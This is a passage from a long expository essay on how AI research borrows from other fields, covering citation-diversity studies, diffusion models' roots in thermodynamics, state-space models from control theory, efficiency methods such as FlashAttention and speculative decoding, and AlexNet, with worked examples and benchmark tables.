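Even so, AI researchers now give a smaller share of their citations to many other disciplines. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, found that early AI papers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, whereas modern ones cite mainly mathematics and computer science. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, studied natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Their index of citation diversity, which is 0 if all citations go to one field and approaches 1 as they spread evenly over many, fell from 0.58 in 1980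 to 0.31 in 2022. Less than 8% of the branch's citations went to linguistics.

The share of citations that go to other disciplines can fall even if papers borrow as much as before. If a typical paper used to cite 20 sources, five of them from other disciplines, and now cites 50, again with five from outside, the outside share has dropped from 25% to 10%. Part of the decline could reflect the rapid growth of AI's own literature.

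More than half of the inspirations in Sternlicht and Hope's database CHIMERA cross disciplines. The largest source outside computing is cognitive science, the study of the mind, which supplied 278 inspirations to computer vision, 211 to machine learning, 184 to general AI, 142 to language processing and 100 to robotics. Together these make up nearly a tenth of all the inspirations in the database. Research on the brain's neurons supplied another 216 to computer vision and machine learning, and the mathematics of optimization and control supplied 83 to machine learning.

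Robotics researchers also borrow from zoology. In one paper, robots explore a large area the way dogs herd sheep, treating the edges of the explored area as the sheep. A few ideas came from outside science, including one based on how a steel hairclip snaps from one shape to another.

Physics hardly appears in the CHIMERA database, where only 25 of the 43,393 concepts belong to statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles. But a passing comparison counts as much as a borrowed theorem. Authors like to say that the brain inspired them, though the resemblance may be loose, and someone who uses an equation from physics may not call it an inspiration at all. The database covers only what authors state in their abstracts, and a language model used to check 2,000 entries classified about 81% as correct.

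### What citations leave out

Authors choose their references partly for their readers. Shi and Evans found that scientists cite journals similar to the one they are publishing in far more than distant ones, probably to appear relevant to reviewers. Uzzi and colleagues note that the newly invented calculus was important in Newton's work on the laws of gravitation, but he presented the laws using accepted geometry. Some of the papers these studies classify as conventional may therefore have come from less conventional thinking.

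The number of citations also depends on the size of the audience. Wagner and colleagues found that international teams tend to make more conventional combinations than other authors. Their papers still get more citations, perhaps because authors in more countries reach more readers. A paper that joins two fields could also get more citations by reaching more readers, without being better than a paper written for one field.

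The most serious gap in the data is the failed combinations that nobody published. Suppose researchers try 1,000 familiar combinations and publish 800, of which 40 become hits. They also try 1,000 unusual ones, but most fail or meet sceptical reviewers, so they publish only 100, of which ten become hits. The unusual combinations look twice as successful among published papers (10% are hits, compared with 5%), but they succeed only a quarter as often per attempt (1%, compared with 4%).

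These numbers are invented, but citation data could not rule them out. Shi and Evans acknowledge that they studied only papers that had passed peer review, and they expect the success of surprising papers to depend partly on the scepticism those papers had to overcome. They would also like to test their model on rejected papers, but in most fields past unpublished papers remain inaccessible.

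## Image generation from the physics of diffusion

The method behind the best-known image generators came from physics, a field that AI researchers rarely mention as an inspiration in their abstracts. A *diffusion model* starts with random noise and removes it little by little until a picture is left. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein introduced the method in 2015, when he was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford with a side interest in non-equilibrium thermodynamics. This is the physics of systems that have not settled down, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. It took another five years for diffusion models to produce pictures as good as those of their main rivals.

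### From a picture to noise and back

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, scale these numbers to run from −1 to 1 and then change each of them 1,000 times by the rule

x_t = √(1 − β_t) × x_(t−1) + √β_t × ε.

Here x_(t−1) is the pixel's value before step t, and x_t is its value afterwards. The number β_t sets how much noise the step adds, and it rises evenly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. The noise term ε is a fresh random number from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

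Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 and the random number is 1.2. In the first step, the pixel becomes 0.99995 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1.2, or about 0.512, a change too small to see. With the same numbers, the last step would move it from 0.5 to about 0.665. Each step shrinks the old value slightly before adding noise, which stops the numbers from growing as noise builds up. After 1,000 steps, only about 0.6% of the original value remains, and every picture is almost pure noise.

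Undoing a step is harder, because many slightly cleaner pictures could have led to the same noisy one. But if the step was small, those possibilities roughly follow a bell curve, so a model only has to estimate the curve's centre. The model is a neural network, which passes numbers through many layers of simple calculations.

Training doesn't require going through the steps one by one. If ᾱ_t is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t, a single calculation gives the noisy pixel:

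x_t = √ᾱ_t × x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε,

where x_0 is the original value. The computer picks a training picture and a step at random, adds the right amount of noise, and asks the network what noise it added. The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

In this formula, ε now stands for the noise in all the pixels, ε_θ for the network's guess, and θ for its adjustable parameters. The double bars and the square mean that the computer squares the error for each pixel and adds up the results. If the noise in one pixel was 1.2 and the network guessed 0.9, that pixel adds 0.09 to the loss.

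To make a new picture, the computer fills a grid with random numbers. It then uses the network to estimate the noise in the grid, subtracts a small part of that noise, and adds a little fresh noise to choose among the possible cleaner pictures. It repeats this second step 1,000 times.

### Thermodynamics, statistics and control theory

In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues tried to solve an old problem in modelling complicated data. A flexible model can rate how plausible any picture is, but turning that rating into a probability means dividing it by the total of the ratings for all possible pictures, and there are usually too many to add up.

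Physicists had a method for avoiding this problem. Christopher Jarzynski's 1997 method and a related statistical method from 2001 convert one probability distribution into another through many small steps. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used such a chain of steps as the model itself. The chain starts from noise, whose probabilities are known, and each step has a probability that a computer can calculate. They also used a result from the mathematician William Feller's 1949 work, which showed that a slow enough diffusion has the same mathematical form when run backwards.

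Statisticians had avoided the impossible sum in a different way. The *score* of a distribution is the direction in which moving a data point increases its probability fastest. Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The score at 190 cm is (170 − 190)/10² = −0.2, which points down towards the average. The score is the slope of the logarithm of the probability, and dividing all the probabilities by the same total doesn't change that slope. *On foundation of generative statistics with G-entropy* (2024) describes *score matching*, a method Aapo Hyvärinen proposed in 2005 that fits a model by making its score as close as possible to that of the data.

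Hyvärinen's calculation was too slow for large networks. In 2011 Pascal Vincent found a faster version that adds noise to the data first. If noise with standard deviation σ changes a pixel's value from x to x̃, the network is trained to output (x − x̃)/σ², which points back to the clean value. Learning the score then amounts to learning to remove noise.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, used this version to generate pictures. They trained one network on ten levels of noise, then started from random pixels and followed the estimated scores from the noisiest level to the cleanest. They did this with Langevin dynamics, which combines steps along the score with random jolts and comes from the physicist Paul Langevin's 1908 work.

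Ho and colleagues showed that the two approaches were almost the same. Dividing the noise that a diffusion model predicts by −√(1 − ᾱ_t) gives an estimate of the score. This connection led them to the simple loss above, which resembles the one Song and Ermon had used.

The contribution from control theory came last. Anderson (1982), in *Reverse-time diffusion equation models*, showed that most random processes described by a diffusion equation have a matching equation that runs backwards in time. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, replaced the separate noising steps with a continuous process and used Anderson's result to reverse it:

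dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² × score] dt + g(t) dw̄.

The function f describes the steady part of the noising process, such as shrinking each value, and g sets the strength of the noise. The last term, dw̄, is a small random change as time runs backward. Researchers choose f and g, so the score is the only unknown, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. The equation's simplicity surprised Yang Song and his co-authors, according to Bain Capital Ventures' *Diffusion Without Tears*.

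Anderson had wanted a tool for cleaning up noisy signals. According to *Drafts and reprint of paper "Reverse-time diffusion equation models" by Anderson*, an entry in the archive of the Australian Academy of Science, the paper attracted no comment for about 40 years and then became one of Anderson's most cited because of AI images. It is an imperfect example of neglected knowledge, because both Song and Ermon's model and Ho's already worked without it. Anderson's equation showed how the two models were related and helped researchers design better ways of generating pictures from them, but finding it in 1990 would not have produced an image generator.

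### The quiet years and the scores that ended them

The first results were modest. In Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art*, Sohl-Dickstein recalled squinting at a coloured blob in the output and thinking it looked like a truck. On handwritten digits, however, the 2015 model was already close to a generative adversarial network. It scored 317 bits on an estimate of how probable each model made real digits (higher is better), compared with 325 for the adversarial network and 349 for a perfect model.

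In a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve by competing. GANs appeared in 2014 and soon made much more realistic pictures than diffusion models did. But they were hard to train and sometimes produced only a narrow range of pictures. For example, a GAN trained on many kinds of animals might produce only dogs.

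Sohl-Dickstein kept promoting the idea, for example in a talk whose slides, made with colleagues, are dated March 2017. Two other groups that year tried related methods with several noise levels, but Song and Ermon write that these tended to produce blurry pictures. Song, then a doctoral student at Stanford, developed the 2019 method without having heard of diffusion models. After the paper came out, Sohl-Dickstein emailed to point out the connection. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, who had just finished a doctorate at Berkeley, used the connection to improve both methods.

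Researchers mostly compare such systems by *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), introduced in 2017. They run real and generated pictures through an image-recognition network and record the features it detects. For a single feature, the distance would be (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where m₁ and m₂ are the averages for the two sets and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. If real pictures average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones average 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the distance is 1.25. The full measure covers many features and the correlations between them. A lower distance is better, and a model that makes good pictures with too little variety scores worse.

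These are the results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, 32 pixels by 32:

| System | Kind | Published | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | GAN | 2018 | 21.7 |
| Song and Ermon | Score matching | July 2019 | 25.32 |
| SNGAN-DDLS | GAN | March 2020 | 15.42 |
| StyleGAN2 + ADA | GAN | June 2020 | 3.26 |
| Ho and colleagues | Diffusion | June 2020 | 3.17 |
| Song and colleagues | Score matching and diffusion | November 2020 | 2.20 |

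Small differences in FID mean little. The score of 3.17 comes from comparing generated pictures with the training photographs, as is usual. It rises to 5.24 when the pictures are compared with photographs not used in training.

GANs still led on larger pictures in 2020. The following year Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, compared the methods at 256 by 256 pixels:

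| Pictures | Best GAN | Best earlier diffusion model | Dhariwal and Nichol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 2.35 | 4.24 | 1.90 |
| Cats | 7.25 | 17.1 | 5.57 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 6.95 | 11.30 | 4.59 |

They suspected that GANs had been ahead partly because researchers had spent years refining their networks, so they did the same for diffusion models. They also added *guidance*, in which a second network, trained to recognise what a noisy picture shows, nudges each step towards pictures it would label as, say, a corgi. On ImageNet, guidance lowered the FID from 10.94 to 4.59. It made the pictures less varied, but they still covered more of the range of real pictures than those from the best GAN. The 2015 paper had already included the mathematics for this and used it to fill in a missing patch in a photograph of bark.

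### What was missing in 2015

Ho's model used the same noising rule as the 2015 one and the same number of steps, so the improvement came from elsewhere. Ho and colleagues tested several combinations of ingredients on CIFAR-10, all with their new network:

| What the network predicts | Loss | Spread of each reverse step | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the cleaner pictures | Full | Learned | 23.69 |
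| Centre of the cleaner pictures | Full | Fixed | 13.22 |
| Noise | Full | Fixed | 13.51 |
| Noise | Simple | Fixed | 3.17 |
| Centre of the cleaner pictures | Simple | Fixed | Training failed |

The "full" loss, from the 2015 paper, measures how probable the model makes the real pictures. The first row is closest to the 2015 recipe, which also learned the spread. Even with the 2020 network, that recipe would only have matched the GANs of 2018. Fixing the spread nearly halved the FID. The simple loss then cut it by another factor of four, but only when the network predicted noise.

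The simple loss works better because the full loss gives too much weight to invisible detail. With the spread set equal to β_t, the full loss weights an error at the second step about 27 times as heavily as one at the last step, although the noise added at the second step is too faint to see. The simple loss weights all steps equally, so training focuses more on the harder task of finding shapes in heavy noise. The resulting model is slightly worse by the standard of the full loss, needing up to 3.75 bits to describe each colour value of a pixel, compared with 3.70 for a model trained on the full loss. Researchers who judged their models by probability, as many did in 2015, would have had a reason to reject the simple loss even though it made the pictures much better.

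The network's contribution is harder to isolate, because Ho and colleagues didn't try the old network with the new loss. The 2015 model used a fairly simple network that processed the picture at several scales. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, designed in 2015 for medical images, which shrinks the picture to capture its overall layout and then enlarges it again, while shortcuts carry the fine detail across. In *Adversarial score matching and improved sampling for image generation* (2020), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues tested score matching with both Song and Ermon's network and Ho's. According to Dhariwal and Nichol, Ho's design made the pictures substantially better.

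Better methods of generating pictures from a trained network helped less. Song and colleagues added steps that correct errors along the way while keeping total computation the same. This improved the FID from 4.88 to 3.62 for the version based on Song and Ermon's noise levels, but only from 3.24 to 3.21 for the version based on Ho's.

Compute was probably not the main obstacle for small pictures. Ho's CIFAR-10 model trained in 10.6 hours on hardware comparable to eight V100 graphics chips. On hardware a tenth as fast, that would have taken about four and a half days, which a well-equipped laboratory could have managed in 2015. Compute was a bigger obstacle for larger pictures. At the speed Ho and colleagues report, their bedroom model took almost 13 days to train. On the slower hardware it would have taken more than four months, and nobody would have started such a run without first getting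 good results on small pictures.

The remaining explanation is a lack of attention. Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine, "I don't think at the time this was seen as exciting". The code was public, so anyone could have continued the work. If more people had been working on diffusion models, someone might have tried the simple loss by accident. Ho believed that only great-looking pictures would win other researchers over, so he concentrated on producing them.

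But Sohl-Dickstein and his colleagues knew about the other half of the solution. Their 2015 paper mentions Hyvärinen's score matching among the existing ways of dealing with the impossible sum, though they didn't connect it to their own method. A literature search in 2016 would have found both ideas, but the searcher would also have had to notice that combining them suggested a better loss. The link between the distant fields of physics and machine learning was in print by 2015, while the link between these two methods within machine learning took until 2020.

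If Vincent's method of 2011 was the last essential part, the full combination came nine years late, though the first half took only four. If the U-Net of 2015 was also essential, the delay was five years. Ho's network also used a few newer parts, including a technique from a 2017 language model for giving the network the current step. If those were essential too, the delay was about three years. Of the three explanations for a late combination, neglect and a missing part both apply, and the 2017 attempts that produced blurry pictures are some evidence for the third, that people tried and failed.

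### A small jump in the scores and a large one in public

Diffusion models improved abruptly compared with their own past. Their FID fell from 25.32 to 3.17, a factor of eight, in the 11 months between Song and Ermon's paper and Ho's. The jump in the state of the art in image generation was smaller. A leading GAN from 2017 had an FID of 36.4 on CIFAR-10, and the state of the art in March 2020 was 15.42, so FID had been halving about every 2.4 years. At that rate, reaching 3.26 would have taken another 5.4 years, but it took three months. The discontinuity was therefore equal to about five years of earlier progress, less than the ten years AI Impacts requires to call a discontinuity substantial.

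However, the cause was a GAN, StyleGAN2 + ADA, which used a new technique for training on limited data and reached an FID of 3.26 shortly before Ho's paper appeared. Ho's paper improved this to 3.17, a gain equal to about five weeks of progress at the old rate. Two data points are a weak basis for a trend, and FID may not be the right scale, but a gain of 0.09 points would be small on any reasonable curve. On larger pictures, diffusion models overtook GANs in 2021 by similarly small margins.

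To the public it looked very different. In 2022 DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion and Imagen, all based on variations of Ho's method, let people turn a typed sentence into a picture. Quanta Magazine shows DALL·E 2's images for the prompt "goldfish slurping Coca-Cola on a beach". Even Ho had not expected this. These systems also required models that represent the meaning of text, which researchers had combined with diffusion models in 2021, and training on huge collections of images from the internet. FID on CIFAR-10 measures none of this. The ability to draw almost anything on request was nearly the first of its kind, so there was little earlier progress to compare it with.

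Diffusion models have kept their lead for longer than many methods in machine learning. Sony AI's *On Writing The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2026) calls them a go-to approach for high-quality generation, and *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists uses in video, protein design, new materials and weather forecasting. Text is more difficult because a word, unlike the brightness of a pixel, can't change by a small amount. One solution is to hide words instead of adding noise. Ho and colleagues showed that a diffusion model that hides one item at a time, in a fixed order, is the same as a model that generates items one after another, as most chatbots do. Google demonstrated an experimental text generator, Gemini Diffusion, in 2025, but the leading chatbots then still wrote one piece of a word at a time.

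## Control theory and computer engineering in language models

A language model that writes text piece by piece needs some record of what came before. Control engineers have kept similar records of machines since about 1960, when Rudolf Kalman helped establish *state-space models*. An autopilot, for example, can keep a short list of numbers, called the *state*, and update it with each new instrument reading instead of storing every reading since take-off.

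Two equations describe each step:

x_k = A x_(k−1) + B u_k

y_k = C x_k

Here u_k is the input at step k, x_k is the state and y_k is the output. In a neural network, A, B and C are usually tables of numbers (matrices) that training adjusts, but single numbers are enough to show how the equations work. Suppose A is 0.5, B is 1, C is 2 and the state starts at 0:

| Step | Input | State | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
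| 1 | 8 | 0.5 × 0 + 8 = 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 8 + 0 = 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 × 4 + 4 = 6 | 12 |

The last output is also a weighted sum of the three inputs, 2 × 4 + 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 8. The weights don't depend on the inputs, so a computer can calculate them in advance and work out all the outputs at once. This suits graphics chips and makes training fast. To generate text, the computer goes back to the step-by-step form, in which each step takes the same amount of work however long the text is.

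The drawback is that old inputs fade. In this example, an input loses half its weight at every step. Even with A at 0.999, less than a ten-millionth of its weight remains after 16,384 steps, while with A at 1.001 the weight grows to about 13 million times its original size.

### Remembering with polynomials

Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, treated memory as the problem of finding the few numbers that best approximate everything a network has received so far. Their method fits a polynomial curve to this history and stores only the curve's coefficients.

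With one coefficient, the curve is a flat line at the average of the inputs. The rule for updating an average at step k is

new average = (1 − 1/k) × old average + (1/k) × input.

The inputs 8, 0 and 4 give running averages of 8, 4 and 4. After the third step, the first input still counts as much as the last. A second coefficient records whether the inputs have tended to rise or fall, and further coefficients add finer detail. Gu and colleagues worked out the exact matrices that update all the coefficients together for the Legendre polynomials, a well-studied family. The network therefore doesn't need to store the history or refit the curve, though it loses any detail the curve leaves out.

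When the group replaced a random matrix with this one, a state-space network's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits, read one pixel at a time, rose from 60% to 98%. But the network needed too much computation and memory for general use. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced a faster version called S4. It splits the matrix into a part that is easy to compute with and a small correction, which reduces the work to a calculation that numerical analysts already knew how to do quickly. In the paper's largest comparison, S4 trained about 30 times as fast as the earlier network and used 33.5 megabytes of memory instead of 13,140.

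S4 worked before anyone could fully explain why. It used the HiPPO matrix but left out the division by elapsed time (the 1/k in the rule above), so the original theory no longer applied. *How to Train Your HiPPO* (Gu, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) later showed that S4 describes the past with an exponentially warped version of the same polynomials.

State-space models were about 60 years old by then, but plain versions struggled even on simple tasks, so they had not been ready for this use. If the HiPPO matrix was the last essential part, S4 followed it by about a year. Someone might have derived the matrix from known mathematics decades earlier, but this would have taken new work as well as reading. The Legendre Memory Unit, a slightly earlier design from research on modelling biological nervous systems, used a similar formula.

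### The jump on Path-X

Most language models are *transformers*, a design from 2017. They use *attention*, which calculates how relevant each piece of text, or *token*, is to every other and combines information accordingly. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, so researchers proposed many versions that need less computation. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) compared ten of these with the standard transformer on a new benchmark of six tasks.

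In the hardest task, Path-X, the model must tell whether any of several dashed lines in a picture connects two circles. Each picture has 128 by 128 pixels, which the model receives as a single row of 16,384 numbers, so two pixels that touch vertically are 128 places apart. No model scored better than the 50% expected from guessing, although the models scored between 67% and 77% on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

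A year later, S4 scored 88% on Path-X and averaged 80.48% over the six tasks, when no earlier model had averaged 60%. Minor changes to the training settings later raised its Path-X score to 96.35%. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022) then reached 98.5% on Path-X with a simpler design in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*.

Earlier models had made no progress on Path-X, so S4's gain can be compared with a past trend only in the average score. Counting Path-X as 50% for models that failed it, the best average had risen from 54.17% to 59.37% in about a year. At that rate, S4's further gain of 21 points would have taken about four years, which is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity. This estimate is uncertain because the trend covers only about a year, and scores that cannot exceed 100% seldom rise in a straight line for long.

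### The same benchmark with pretraining

Tay and colleagues excluded *pretraining*, in which a network is first trained on a general task, such as filling in missing words. They wanted the benchmark to run with little computing power and to compare designs rather than training methods. But pretraining was already standard for language models in 2020.

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, reintroduced pretraining without adding any data. In one version, they hid part of each training example (half the pixels in pictures) and trained the network to fill in the gaps. In another, the network learned to predict each item from the ones before it. In both versions, they then trained the network on the answers.

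| Model | Pretrained on the task's data? | Path-X (%) | Average of six tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2020 settings | No | 50 (chance) | 53.7 |
| Transformer, 2020 settings | Yes | 88.1 | 81.8 |
| Larger transformer | No | 84.7 | 74.3 |
| Larger transformer | Yes | 93.0 | 86.2 |
| S4, updated version | No | 96.4 | 86.1 |
| S4, updated version | Yes | 96.9 | 86.8 |

Pretraining raised the ordinary transformer's average by 28 points, to slightly above S4's 2021 score. The network was the same size, though on the longest inputs each block of 4,096 pixels could attend only to itself and its neighbours. Extra computing time doesn't seem to explain the gain. In a test with a fixed number of passes through the data, using a fifth of them for pretraining raised the larger transformer's score from 75.0% to 84.5% on small photographs and from 79.1% to 90.2% on film reviews.

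The larger transformer also used a newer way of encoding each item's position, and scored 84.7% on Path-X without pretraining. If that figure is right, some of the original failure came from the settings rather than from attention. The paper's appendix mentions a transformer without pretraining that never exceeded 52% on its training data, but this was presumably the one with the 2020 settings.

These results make the sudden advance look much smaller. S4 jumped ahead under the benchmark's rules, but those rules hid how well an ordinary transformer could do with pretraining, a standard training method. Amos and colleagues trained their Path-X transformers for at most five days on four graphics chips, which many laboratories could have afforded in 2020. But they used a memory-saving method from 2022, so an earlier attempt would have been harder. Researchers had neglected to combine pretraining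 with this benchmark, and they didn't need ideas from a distant field to do it.

Pretraining also made the HiPPO matrix less important. S4 with random starting values scored 73.6% on Path-X without pretraining and 91.1% with it. But S4 kept some of its advantage over transformers. A pretrained S4 scored 96.5% at recognising spoken words from raw sound, compared with 91.5% for the best pretrained transformer. On a version of Path-X with 65,536 pixels, S4 reached 87.1%, while the transformer needed too much computation to run.

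### Mamba and the mixed designs

S4 generated text about 60 times as fast as a transformer but was slightly worse at predicting it, even though a network with a good memory should be well suited to long texts. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) attributed the weaker predictions to S4's fixed matrices. Because these treat all inputs alike, the model can't keep an important name while ignoring the filler around it.

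In Mamba, some of the numbers that control the update depend on the current input. In the example with inputs 8, 0 and 4, this would be like setting A to 1 and B to 0 for an unimportant word, which leaves the state unchanged. The computer can no longer calculate all the weights in advance, so Gu and Dao wrote a procedure that updates the state within a graphics chip's fast memory. Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size, and a version with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice as large.

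Mamba does much worse than S4 on Long Range Arena, the benchmark that made S4 known. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) gives averages of 66.4% for Mamba and 84.0% for S4 on five of its tasks. A large gain on that benchmark was therefore a poor guide to which model would be better for language.

Researchers are still borrowing from control theory and signal processing. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted a more accurate way of turning continuous equations into separate steps, and let each part of the model handle several inputs and outputs at once. It also restored the complex numbers that S4 had used and Mamba had dropped, which allow the state to rotate. If each 1 in a string of bits turns the state by 180 degrees, two 1s return it to its starting direction, so the direction shows whether the number of 1s is odd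 or even. Mamba-2, the previous version, did no better than guessing on some tasks of this kind. The gains on language tests were smaller. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best Mamba-3 averaged 2.2 percentage points more than a transformer.

Recent designs combine state-space layers with attention because a fixed-size state has to discard detail, while attention can look up any earlier token but needs more computing resources. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison at 8 billion parameters in which a hybrid with a small share of attention layers beat both pure designs. It also describes a model with hundreds of billions of parameters that has one standard attention layer for every seven layers of linear attention, a close relative of the state-space model. According to *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models*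 (2026), a small Qwen3.5 model has 18 linear layers and six attention layers, while Falcon-H1 has both kinds of processing in every layer.

Lahoti and colleagues write that large mixed models match pure transformers and are much more efficient. The main lasting benefit of borrowing from control theory has therefore been greater efficiency.

### Three faster borrowings

Computer engineering has also made language models more efficient. Graphics chips often sit idle while waiting for data. Lahoti and colleagues estimate that an Nvidia H100 chip must do about 295 calculations per byte of data moved to stay fully busy, but Mamba does only about 2.5 per byte when it generates text. Transformers also waste time and memory, and three ideas already familiar elsewhere in computing reduced that waste.

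Since at least the 1980s, computer scientists have analysed algorithms by counting how often they move data between fast and slow memory. *FlashAttention* (2022) applied this analysis to transformers. A graphics chip has a small fast memory and a much larger slow one. Standard attention writes a score for every pair of tokens to the slow memory, nearly 17 million scores for a text of 4,096 tokens, and then reads them back. FlashAttention loads a block of tokens into the fast memory, does all the computation on it there, and keeps only running totals.

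The answer is still exact, because attention is a weighted average and can be computed from running totals. Suppose three tokens have the values 10, 20 and 30, with weights 1, 3 and 4. The average is (10 + 60 + 120)/8, or 23.75. If the first block contains the first two tokens, the computer stores a sum of 70 and a total weight of 4. The next block adds 120 to the sum and 4 to the weight, which gives the same average. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports a speed-up of two to three times over standard attention. The number of calculations still grows with the square of the text's length, but the memory needed grows only in proportion to the length.

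**Speculative decoding.** Processors have long predicted which instructions a program will need next and run them early, discarding the work if the prediction is wrong. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) applied this idea to generating text. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which takes much less time than generating them one by one.

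A rule for accepting drafts ensures that the text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Suppose the small model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The computer accepts "dog" whenever the small model drafts it, but accepts "cat" only half the time and otherwise replaces it with "dog". "Cat" then appears with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and "dog" with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, the same as under the large model.

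If the large model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 0.8, a draft of four tokens yields about 3.4 tokens per check on average, including one that the large model adds itself. Drafting also takes time, so the real gain is smaller. Leviathan and colleagues measured a speed-up of two to three times on T5-XXL, a large Google model. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) later compared methods on another model and found speed-ups of only 1.31 to 1.80 times for Leviathan's method on several tasks, while the best newer version reached 2.81. *Speculative Decoding* (2022), which first appeared eight months before Leviathan's paper, also took the idea from processors. Two groups published it in the same year, which suggests that it wasn't hard to find once people needed it.

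While a transformer writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token. A server handles many conversations at once, and their lengths aren't known in advance. If it reserves room for 2,048 tokens and the answer takes 200, about 90% of the space is wasted. Operating systems have dealt with this problem since the 1960s by paging, which divides memory into small pages that can lie anywhere and tracks them in a table. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) applied paging to language models in a program called vLLM. With pages of 16 tokens, the 200-token answer needs 13 pages and wastes only eight places. Conversations that begin with the same text can also share pages.

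vLLM served two to four times as much text as the best earlier systems on the same hardware, with no loss of accuracy. This is a gain in the total amount of text per second, which doesn't necessarily make a single answer faster.

The dates in this table for when the need arose are approximate:

| Method | Borrowed from | Measured gain | Need arose | Published | Sign of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
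| FlashAttention | Analysis of memory traffic | Attention 2–3 times as fast | 2017, with the transformer | May 2022 | Amos and colleagues used it as their default in 2023 |
| Speculative decoding | Processor design | Text 2–3 times as fast, less in some later tests | About 2019, with very large models | 2022 | The 2024 comparison covers six versions |
| vLLM | Operating systems | 2–4 times as much text served | Late 2022, with ChatGPT | September 2023 | Became a leading open-source program for running models |

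*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls vLLM the most widely adopted program of its kind. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (March 2026) extends the processor idea further.

### Does quick adoption rule out a large overhang?

These methods spread quickly partly because they were easy to try. An engineer could test one on an existing model without retraining it and measure how much faster the model ran, and the quality of the text didn't suffer. The fields were also not very distant, since many people who build AI systems learned about processors and operating systems as students.

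The size of a knowledge overhang depends on how many useful combinations become possible each year and how long they go unused. If ten become possible each year, about 30 are unused at any time when the delay is three years, and about 300 when it is 30 years. The delays of about one to five years in the table suggest a small overhang in this part of engineering.

But they couldn't have been much longer, because transformers have existed only since 2017 and public chatbots on this scale only since late 2022. The table leaves out useful ideas that nobody has applied yet. Combinations that are harder to test, or that come from fields programmers don't study, may also go unused for longer.

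FlashAttention is the best evidence that a useful combination can go untried for years even in a popular subject. Researchers knew from the start that attention required a lot of computation, and one study by Tay and colleagues compared ten attempts to make it more efficient. According to *FlashAttention*, many such attempts reduced the number of calculations but ignored the time spent moving data, so they were often little faster in practice. Someone who knew both language models and computer engineering could probably have suggested reducing data movement several years earlier, and a skilled programmer could have tested the idea without any new discovery.

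## How large the jumps in machine learning have been

FlashAttention and other ideas borrowed from computer engineering made existing models more efficient to run. The most cited leap in ability came from AlexNet, an image-recognition program that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Programs in this contest sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counts as wrong if the right category is not among the program's five best guesses.

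AlexNet joined three things:

- A layered network whose design goes back to studies of vision. Around 1960 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in cats' brains that respond to edges at a particular place and angle. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network on this plan in 1980, and by 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a similar one to read handwritten digits.
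- Graphics chips made for games. AlexNet trained on two of them for five to six days.
- A very large set of labelled images. ImageNet came out in 2009, and the contest supplied about 1.2 million training photographs, when most earlier collections had only tens of thousands.

In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights slides across the picture and gives a high output wherever the patch beneath it matches a pattern, such as a slanted edge. Later layers combine these patterns into larger ones. A grid in AlexNet's first layer covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. A grid covering a whole picture of 224 by 224 pixels would need 150,528.

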